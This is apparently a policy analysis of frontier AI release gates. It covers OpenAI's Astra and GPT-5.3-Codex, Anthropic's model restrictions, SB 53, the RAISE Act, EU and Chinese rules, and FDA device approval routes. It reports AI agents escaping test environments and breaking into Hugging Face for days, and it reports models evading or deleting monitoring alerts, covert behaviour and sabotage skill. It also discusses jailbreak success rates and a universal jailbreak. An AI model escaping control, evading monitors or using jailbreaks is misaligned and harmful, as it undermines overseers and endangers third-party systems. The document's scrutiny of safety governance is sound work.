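The two-week pause is the best-known restriction, but it is weak evidence that the framework constrains OpenAI. OpenAI ties the pause to the Hugging Face incident, which involved other models. A company whose software had just broken into another firm would have good reason to stop and repair its systems even without a framework.

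The change in monitoring is better evidence. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests, with tools, a model at least as capable as Sol. After the 7 August finding, it extended this requirement to every other run in which Astra uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. So the finding made OpenAI pay for monitoring that its response to the incident had not required.

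The effect on the release date is harder to measure. The 27 days between the warning and the release are not the length of the delay, because OpenAI had not publicly committed to a date before 7 August and would have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation. The White House official's remark suggests that OpenAI had an earlier date in mind, and on 1 September the company wrote that it had delayed parts of both development and release. A delay of days or weeks therefore seems likely, but only OpenAI's internal schedule could show its length.

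The company had other reasons to slow down. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the slowdown by saying that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outpacing safety. That reason is broader than the Critical threshold and depends on what the company's leaders feel. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause because she thinks developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. On that view the cause of the delay matters less, but outsiders still need to know it to predict the next one.

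### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI's most quoted evidence comes from its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models somewhat. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those models, so it expected them to do badly. If the 91.5% comes from the same set, part of the gap reflects the choice of prompts. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, in case Astra had merely learned to resist the attacks in its training.

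It is also unclear what 91.5% means for safety. About one request in 12 got through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker also has to get past other safeguards, including software that scans conversations and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI needed to set a pass mark in advance, because Astra would have passed at 90% and failed at 95%. Without a published pass mark, readers can only conclude that Astra did better than Sol.

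Tests of the whole set of safeguards are more relevant. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards, and they got more feedback than an ordinary user would about what had blocked their attempts. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing. Testing should work this way, but finding new jailbreaks also suggests that more remain.

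Jailbreak tests do not cover the danger that appeared in July, when models broke into other systems without a malicious user. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

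Based on this evidence, Astra was probably safer to release than Sol would have been with the same abilities. The evidence is not enough to establish that Astra's risk was low enough, because Astra was also much better at attacking systems and OpenAI has not published how much risk it would accept. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

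### How the release changed

The public version of Astra refuses most advanced cyber work. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to offer some of these more widely through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations it has vetted as defenders.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to write a working demonstration of an attack. Defenders use such demonstrations to check whether a flaw is serious. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Both versions can do much of the work of finding and repairing flaws, although Daybreak Blue does it more reliably.

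But OpenAI had already limited Sol, which it had rated only High, in nearly the same way. Sol completed 5% of the demonstration tasks by default and 90% with Daybreak Blue, so most of the gap between ordinary and vetted users existed before any model reached Critical. The clearer changes for Astra were the small group of testers who had advanced access at launch and a new system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions when customers use it with tools. If it detects a serious problem, the system can pause or end the task.

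OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). The monitoring can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company is unlikely to accept such drawbacks in its most valuable product unless it takes the danger seriously, although it might have taken it just as seriously without a threshold called Critical.

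In Astra's case, the gate changed the release and probably delayed it, but did not prevent it. The written threshold led to extra monitoring and security within days. OpenAI's leaders judged those measures sufficient without a published standard that the measures could have failed.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter gate for training. Its September guidelines would require a safety case before the company starts or continues a major reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on the guidelines, a colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. The Safety Advisory Group has no such power over releases. Even if OpenAI adopts the guidelines in full, a reviewer who can veto a training run might still be unable to block the finished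 model's release.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards written in advance

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, while its promise to stop was still in force. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people who had basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

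Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this. But it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous weapons-related answers in real time, and limits on how quickly data can leave the company's servers, which make it harder to steal the model's weights.

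The written gate seems to have been a major reason for this outcome. Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Unlike OpenAI with its Critical level, Anthropic had also described the required safeguards before it had a model that might need them.

Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stronger standard, after ruling out the need for ASL-3. Since the company's general concern about weapons was the same for both models, the different treatment is better explained by what it found about each one. Without a policy, Anthropic might still have protected its most capable model more heavily, but it would have had less reason to prepare those protections in advance.

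Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed the standard it was about to have to meet. Its revised policy no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this, because such insiders are very hard to stop. The gate did not stop the release of Opus 4, and there is no public sign that it delayed it, but it did lead Anthropic to add safeguards that Sonnet 4 went without.

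### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction without a gate

Anthropic went much further with its next major restriction, when it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model, announced in April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

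By then Anthropic had replaced its promise to stop with the looser policy of February 2026. The company explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks that the model could have crossed. Anthropic's leaders separately judged that a general release would be too dangerous. Ordinary customers could not use the model, whereas anyone could use the standard version of Astra within a month of OpenAI's first warning. Anthropic's restriction was the tightest of the three, even though no written gate applied.

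Judging frameworks by counting the models that companies hold back can mislead. Mythos Preview would count as a success for Anthropic's policy, although the policy did not cause the decision to withhold it. That decision also weakens the argument that companies will restrict a valuable product only when a rule forces them to. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, at least for a time, possibly out of concern about attacks, fear of being blamed for one, or a wish to build trust with governments and large customers.

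But judgements of this kind are hard to predict. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Axios recalled that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release. In August, while OpenAI was holding back training runs, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies had recently found their models breaking into real systems during tests. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were stronger. But no written requirement had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so outsiders had no agreed test for whether the company was loosening its restrictions too soon.

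## What does the law add to developers' own gates?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because its leaders judged a general release too dangerous, and OpenAI released Astra without publishing the standard that its safeguards had met. Either company could have decided otherwise without breaking a published rule. Lawmakers have begun to limit that freedom. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and California can fine developers that don't follow theirs. The European Union requires developers to keep the risk from their models acceptable. China requires companies to pass a state review before offering a generative AI service to the public.

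### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

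The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. But the law sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards. A company could write that its chief executive will read the test results and then decide, and it would comply if the chief executive did so. The developer still chooses the trigger, the prerequisite and the decision-maker, but California adds a legal consequence for ignoring them.

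SB 53 also contains a small gate. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This gate requires only publication, so a company could report alarming results and release the model the same day.

The developer may also rewrite its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the justification doesn't have to be good. The statute does not expressly bar a developer from applying a change before publishing it. A developer might argue that it can loosen a requirement, release a model under the looser version and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might reject that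 argument because the developer's duty is to comply with a published framework.

A developer that fails to follow its own framework, misses a required report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees who assess or manage these risks may report suspected violations to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. This protection may matter more than the penalty, because outsiders rarely know whether a company followed its internal procedures.

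Much of the other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and the law exempts these from public records requests. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the law defines this narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, so the July break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It could qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but a company could dispute nearly every part of that description.

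### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's design. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million. The reporting deadline is shorter than California's, which gets information to officials sooner but does not make the developer's own gate stricter.

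Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no other state had required such audits. An annual audit could catch a missed test or a skipped review that the company would not have reported. It will be much less useful for checking a promise as vague as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

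### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of its taking effect, and it turned on how to read a table.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests behind that rating: hacking puzzles, attacks on known weaknesses in web applications, and multi-step break-ins on simulated networks. The model passed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, and was the first to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets. OpenAI considered reaching these thresholds necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since none of the tests involved a well-defended target with people watching for intruders. It applied the rating anyway because it could no longer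 rule out High capability.

If OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, its Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment."

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards and had broken a commitment that SB 53 now made legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

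The framework's table has columns for the capability threshold, the risk that follows from it and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, which describes how a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's monitoring and compromise the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI argues that a safeguard isn't needed when the danger it guards against is absent. Its critics read the safeguards column as written, without that condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

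OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, but it fits badly with another part of the framework. There, OpenAI suggests arguments a Safeguards Report could use to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. The company could therefore have written the report, argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and let the Safety Advisory Group judge the evidence. Instead, it used the same argument to conclude that no report was required.

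OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only by checking records afterwards. It concedes in the system card that this would not prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal use would require. If the duty applied, OpenAI would have had to improve its monitoring or rely almost entirely on the claim that the model lacked autonomy.

The evidence for that claim was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or fixed threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks using a computer's command line. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

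Some of the system card's other findings also sit awkwardly with OpenAI's conclusion:

- In one simulated break-in, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts that its attack had set off. The exercise called for evading the defences, so this is not a sign of bad intentions, but it does show some ability to defeat monitoring.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
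- Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found low but not zero rates of covert behaviour. It warned that the model's skill at sabotaging AI research might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do.

None of this proves long-range autonomy. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and working for hours on one problem is easier than running a whole attack undirected. But OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it also could not rule out with any confidence. A precautionary rule that applies to only half of a condition gives much less protection than it seems to.

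In the system card published with the release, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in a later version, which it does not appear to have published. If the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before a model depended on it. SB 53 offers little help here. It required OpenAI to publish a new version and a justification within 30 days if it was changing the rule, but required nothing if it was only explaining what the rule had always meant.

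Only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and only the attorney general could ask it to impose the penalty. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models had worked on their own for days and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards seem to have been required even on OpenAI's reading. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier, but it does show why the disputed clause mattered, since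 its purpose was to stop models from escaping their test environments.

### California turns to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the state sued on 16 November.

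The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs that the models had escaped. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

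The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, and does not cite SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53, because a company can violate the unfair competition law by breaking another statute. The older laws are clearly attractive because the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its unsafe testing, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. If the state wins, a judge could impose a full precondition gate that OpenAI did not write, by forbidding certain tests until the company puts specific protections in place.

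The state also claims that OpenAI misled the public by describing strict controls while failing to follow its own policies. A company can therefore face a deception claim over its framework even if no law required it to write the framework. But a lawyer who reads such a complaint will probably advise the next developer to promise less or use vaguer words.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have tried the same approach. In November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business for unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages. The groups cannot claim SB 53's penalties, which the legislature reserved for the attorney general.

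### Europe's duty to keep risk acceptable

Under California's law, the main issue with a framework is whether the developer followed it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can also ask whether the developer did enough to reduce risk. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

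A company can show that it complies by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties some other way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer defines levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and states which levels it would accept and why. The developer then tests the model, allows a safety margin for error, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It also sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

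The developer still proposes its own definition of "acceptable" and needs no permission to release, but the AI Office can challenge that definition. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

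OpenAI released Astra a month after those powers began. If OpenAI offered the model in Europe, the AI Office could ask what risk levels it had set and when. Outsiders lacked this information when they tried to judge whether Astra had passed a real test. The answer might not become public, but an official could find out whether OpenAI had set the levels before it saw the test results.

### Why companies write a second framework

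On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework beside its Preparedness Framework. It says the new document explains how its practices fit specific legal duties, naming SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice.

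The legal lists of dangers do not match the companies' own. For instance, the EU code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's governance framework covers it, but its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not. The thresholds for severe harm also differ. OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework around harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, while California's law starts at more than 50. A model that could plausibly help someone kill 200 people would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

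A second document may also limit a company's legal exposure. If SB 53 makes a company comply with its "frontier AI framework", the company's obligations depend on which document counts as that framework. In February the Midas Project could point to the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has had a basis for arguing that only the governance framework binds it, although it has not given this as a reason for the split. The split could help safety by letting a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it falls short, but it could also leave the firmest promises in a document that nobody can enforce.

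Despite the split, the law still covers the voluntary document in part. SB 53 separately forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary framework while ignoring it could violate that rule. It could avoid a violation by revising the framework first, as Anthropic did openly when it withdrew its promise to stop.

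### China's review before launch

In China, the state decides whether a product can launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The company tests its own service, or hires someone to do so, and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application and may test the service before passing it to the national office. The company may not launch the service until the filing is complete.

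This gate has pass marks, which Western frameworks lack. A technical standard from February 2024 required companies to sample at least 1,000 test questions, and the model had to answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

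China's gate is stricter than California's, but it covers different risks. Its numbers mostly measure control over content. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of personal rights. A model could score perfectly and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not have stopped an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

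By the end of 2024 the regulator had counted 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year. It publishes only the services that pass, so the count doesn't show how often it refuses, and Utah's list of authorised pilots has the same gap. Delays are easier to find. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after getting approval. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator was holding up AI services that Apple planned to offer with the Chinese company Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If that report was right, no test result could have secured approval, and a state's power to withhold permission for safety can also be used for other reasons.

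### Voluntary review in the United States

The US federal government tests some frontier models before release, but apparently only when developers let it. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the centre's experts used it to find previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also gave access to the UK's AI Security Institute, with one of the main safeguards switched on. The institute's testers took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguard for many different requests. It succeeded on 78% of requests when given up to 200 attempts at each.

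OpenAI published that result and released the model. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that its monitoring would still catch people who used them, and that it could fix them quickly. The decision may have been sound, since the institute had tested only one layer of protection. But neither government had a say in the decision. A regulator with the power to block the release could have asked for the fix first.

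American developers still faced no clear federal gate by the autumn. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, described President Trump's recent safety framework as "self-regulatory", with companies beginning to adopt it in early October. A broader AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Until Congress passes a law with a federal gate, an American developer can show its model to the government, receive a bad result and still deploy it.

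## How do medical devices earn wider use?

A company that wants to sell a new kind of heart valve in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first to try the valve in patients and then to sell it. A company with a new infusion pump may only have to show that its pump is much like one already on sale. Neither company can ignore a bad result, whereas an AI developer can ignore one from a voluntary federal test. But the two companies have to prove very different things, and far more devices take the pump's easier route.

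### Three classes, three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks and includes infusion pumps and most AI software that reads medical scans. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as heart valves. A device that resembles nothing on the market also starts in class III, even if it is fairly harmless.

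If a device poses a significant risk, the company needs an investigational device exemption before testing it in patients. To get one, the company gives the FDA its laboratory evidence, its study plan and the number of patients it wants to enrol. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical evidence for a high-risk device as one feasibility study and one pivotal study. The feasibility study is small, so a bad design harms few people and the company can still change it. The pivotal study is larger and supplies the main evidence for approval.

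There are three main routes to market:

- *Premarket approval* is for class III devices. The company must provide reasonable assurance, from evidence about the device itself, that it is safe and effective.
- *De Novo classification* is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The company must show that controls such as performance standards and warnings are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. Later devices can then use it as a point of comparison.
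- *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law, is for devices that resemble an existing one. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale that did not itself need premarket approval.

Even premarket approval often rests on a single trial. Between 2005 and 2020 the FDA approved 156 high-risk heart and blood vessel devices based on 165 pivotal trials, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. The trial need not be randomised either, as the cardiologist Rita Redberg told her university, UCSF (2013).

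The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) provides data for comparing the routes. The figures below cover applications from the year ending September 2024, nearly all of which the FDA had closed by June 2026.

| Route | Accepted for review | Refused | Withdrawn or dropped | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,462 | 141 | 425 | 144 days |
| De Novo | 72 | 18 | 25 | 248 days |
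| Premarket approval | 67 | 9 | 6 | 320 days without an advisory panel |

The premarket approval row includes requests for major changes to approved devices. Its nine refusals are "not approvable" decisions, which a company can try to reverse by fixing the problems.

The FDA reports clearing 95% of 510(k) applications, but that rate counts only the applications it ruled on. Including those that companies withdrew or stopped pursuing, the FDA cleared about 83% of the applications it had accepted for review. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time a company spends answering questions. The average application took 144 days, of which the FDA had it for 75 and the company for 69.

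A device can also change a good deal after approval. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, in 2025 the FDA approved 41 new devices through the premarket approval route and 2,210 supplements, which permit changes to devices already approved. A new medical use generally requires substantial clinical data, but many changes to materials, software or labels do not. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that researchers have linked supplements to a 30% higher risk of recall. This link doesn't prove the changes caused the recalls, because companies may modify a device more often when it sells widely or has problems.

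### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The predicate system lets small differences add up. Suppose each new version of an implant is 5% larger than the last. Any two neighbouring versions are nearly the same size, but the tenth new version is 63% larger than the original. If each company compared its version only with the one before, nobody would have had to test the tenth in patients. A company can also compare different parts of its device with different predicates.

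This is roughly how the ASR hip reached patients. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, made the ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. Wear between the two surfaces can release metal particles that damage the tissue around the joint. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, traced the implant's predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, and found 95 different devices. It also criticised the 510(k) route more generally, because nobody has assessed the safety and effectiveness of many predicates, and doctors have stopped using some because of poor results. According to Infection Control Today, a company could even cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found that its maker had misrepresented it.

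Ardaugh and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown the ASR to be safe and effective. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they argued that a clinical trial might have revealed its high rate of repeat operations. Australia's national joint registry had revealed the problem after nine months, and the rate later got much worse. A trial might also have missed it, because a national registry covers far more patients than a typical trial and can detect smaller differences.

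One hip implant can't show how often such chains lead to harm. The researchers chose the ASR because it had failed, and a good implant could have just as many predecessors. But the case shows a gap in the rules, since a company could meet the requirement at every step in the chain and still sell a permanent implant that nobody had tested in a trial.

### The FDA's defence and later reforms

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. The FDA kept it. In the agency's defence, a company whose new device uses different technology must show with data that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate, and reviewers can ask for a clinical study. Requiring a new trial for every small improvement would also delay better devices and expose patients to research that might teach doctors little.

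The argument that a new device is as safe as its predicate is good when the predicate has a long, well-documented record. It is much weaker when nobody knows how well the predicate works.

In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study how the devices were performing in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 the agency began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, and none appears to have received it since. But surgeons had largely stopped using them by 2016, so the stricter requirement may have prevented few sales.

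For other devices, reform has relied more on advice. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA recommended that companies choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but the guidance is not binding.

### Evidence that comes after approval

The FDA can approve a high-risk device on the condition that the company studies it further. It may also let the company collect some of the evidence after approval instead of before.

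Rathi and colleagues checked how often companies complete studies of medical devices after approval. They followed 28 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011, and used a public trial registry to find the status of 204 later studies. By January 2020, eight to ten years after approval, companies had completed 25 of the 33 studies that the FDA had required, or 76%. The researchers did not compare completion dates with deadlines, so the share that finished on time could be much lower.

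The requirement may still have helped. Of the other 171 studies, which companies and independent researchers had started without an FDA order, only 51% were complete. But required studies may be easier to finish, for instance if they follow patients from the pivotal trial for longer. Final results were public for 37% of all 204 studies.

Children's devices have a worse record. *High-risk Therapeutic Devices Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered approvals from 2016 to 2021. Fewer than half of the devices had a required study that enrolled children, and companies had completed only one of those studies, although some devices were too new for much follow-up.

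A company has little reason to hurry further trials once it can sell its device. An expert quoted in the scoping review called the incentive to run a proper trial after approval "so low". In October 2022 the FDA issued guidance intended to get required studies started and finished sooner. An industry group had objected to an enrolment deadline in one of the drafts, according to *Deadlines a sticking point in FDA's Section 522 studies draft guidance* (McCarty, 2022).

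Later evidence matters because pivotal trials miss many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk treatment devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, about 35% had had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval. The pivotal studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Yet the researchers traced 72% of the recalls to causes that predated approval, such as faulty design.

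Few features of the devices or their trials consistently predicted a recall. Serious recalls were more common among devices with a required follow-up study (40%) than among those without one (23%). The FDA may have ordered studies of the devices it was most worried about, or the studies may have uncovered more faults, so the difference doesn't mean that the studies made the devices less safe.

The FDA also relies on manufacturers to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* covers more than four million reports from late 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within 30 days, and three companies accounted for more than half of the late ones.

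### Approving an AI system's updates in advance

Changes to AI software are harder to regulate because a company may want to retrain it every few months. A significant change would normally need another FDA review. Under a 2022 law, a company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without asking permission each time.

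A plan has three main parts: the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and release the update, provided that the new version still catches at least 90% of strokes in a fresh set of scans and does no worse for any age group. The company would need a new review to make the program detect tumours as well.

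The FDA thus agrees to the standard before anyone sees the update's results. Outsiders could not confirm that the standard for OpenAI's Astra safeguards was set before the results were known. But the device company runs the later tests itself and can release a passing update before the FDA has seen the results. If its test scans come from a few well-equipped hospitals, the update might pass and still do badly elsewhere.

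The law also prevents these plans from lengthening the chain of predicates. A rival that wants to use the stroke program as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the company later updated under its plan.

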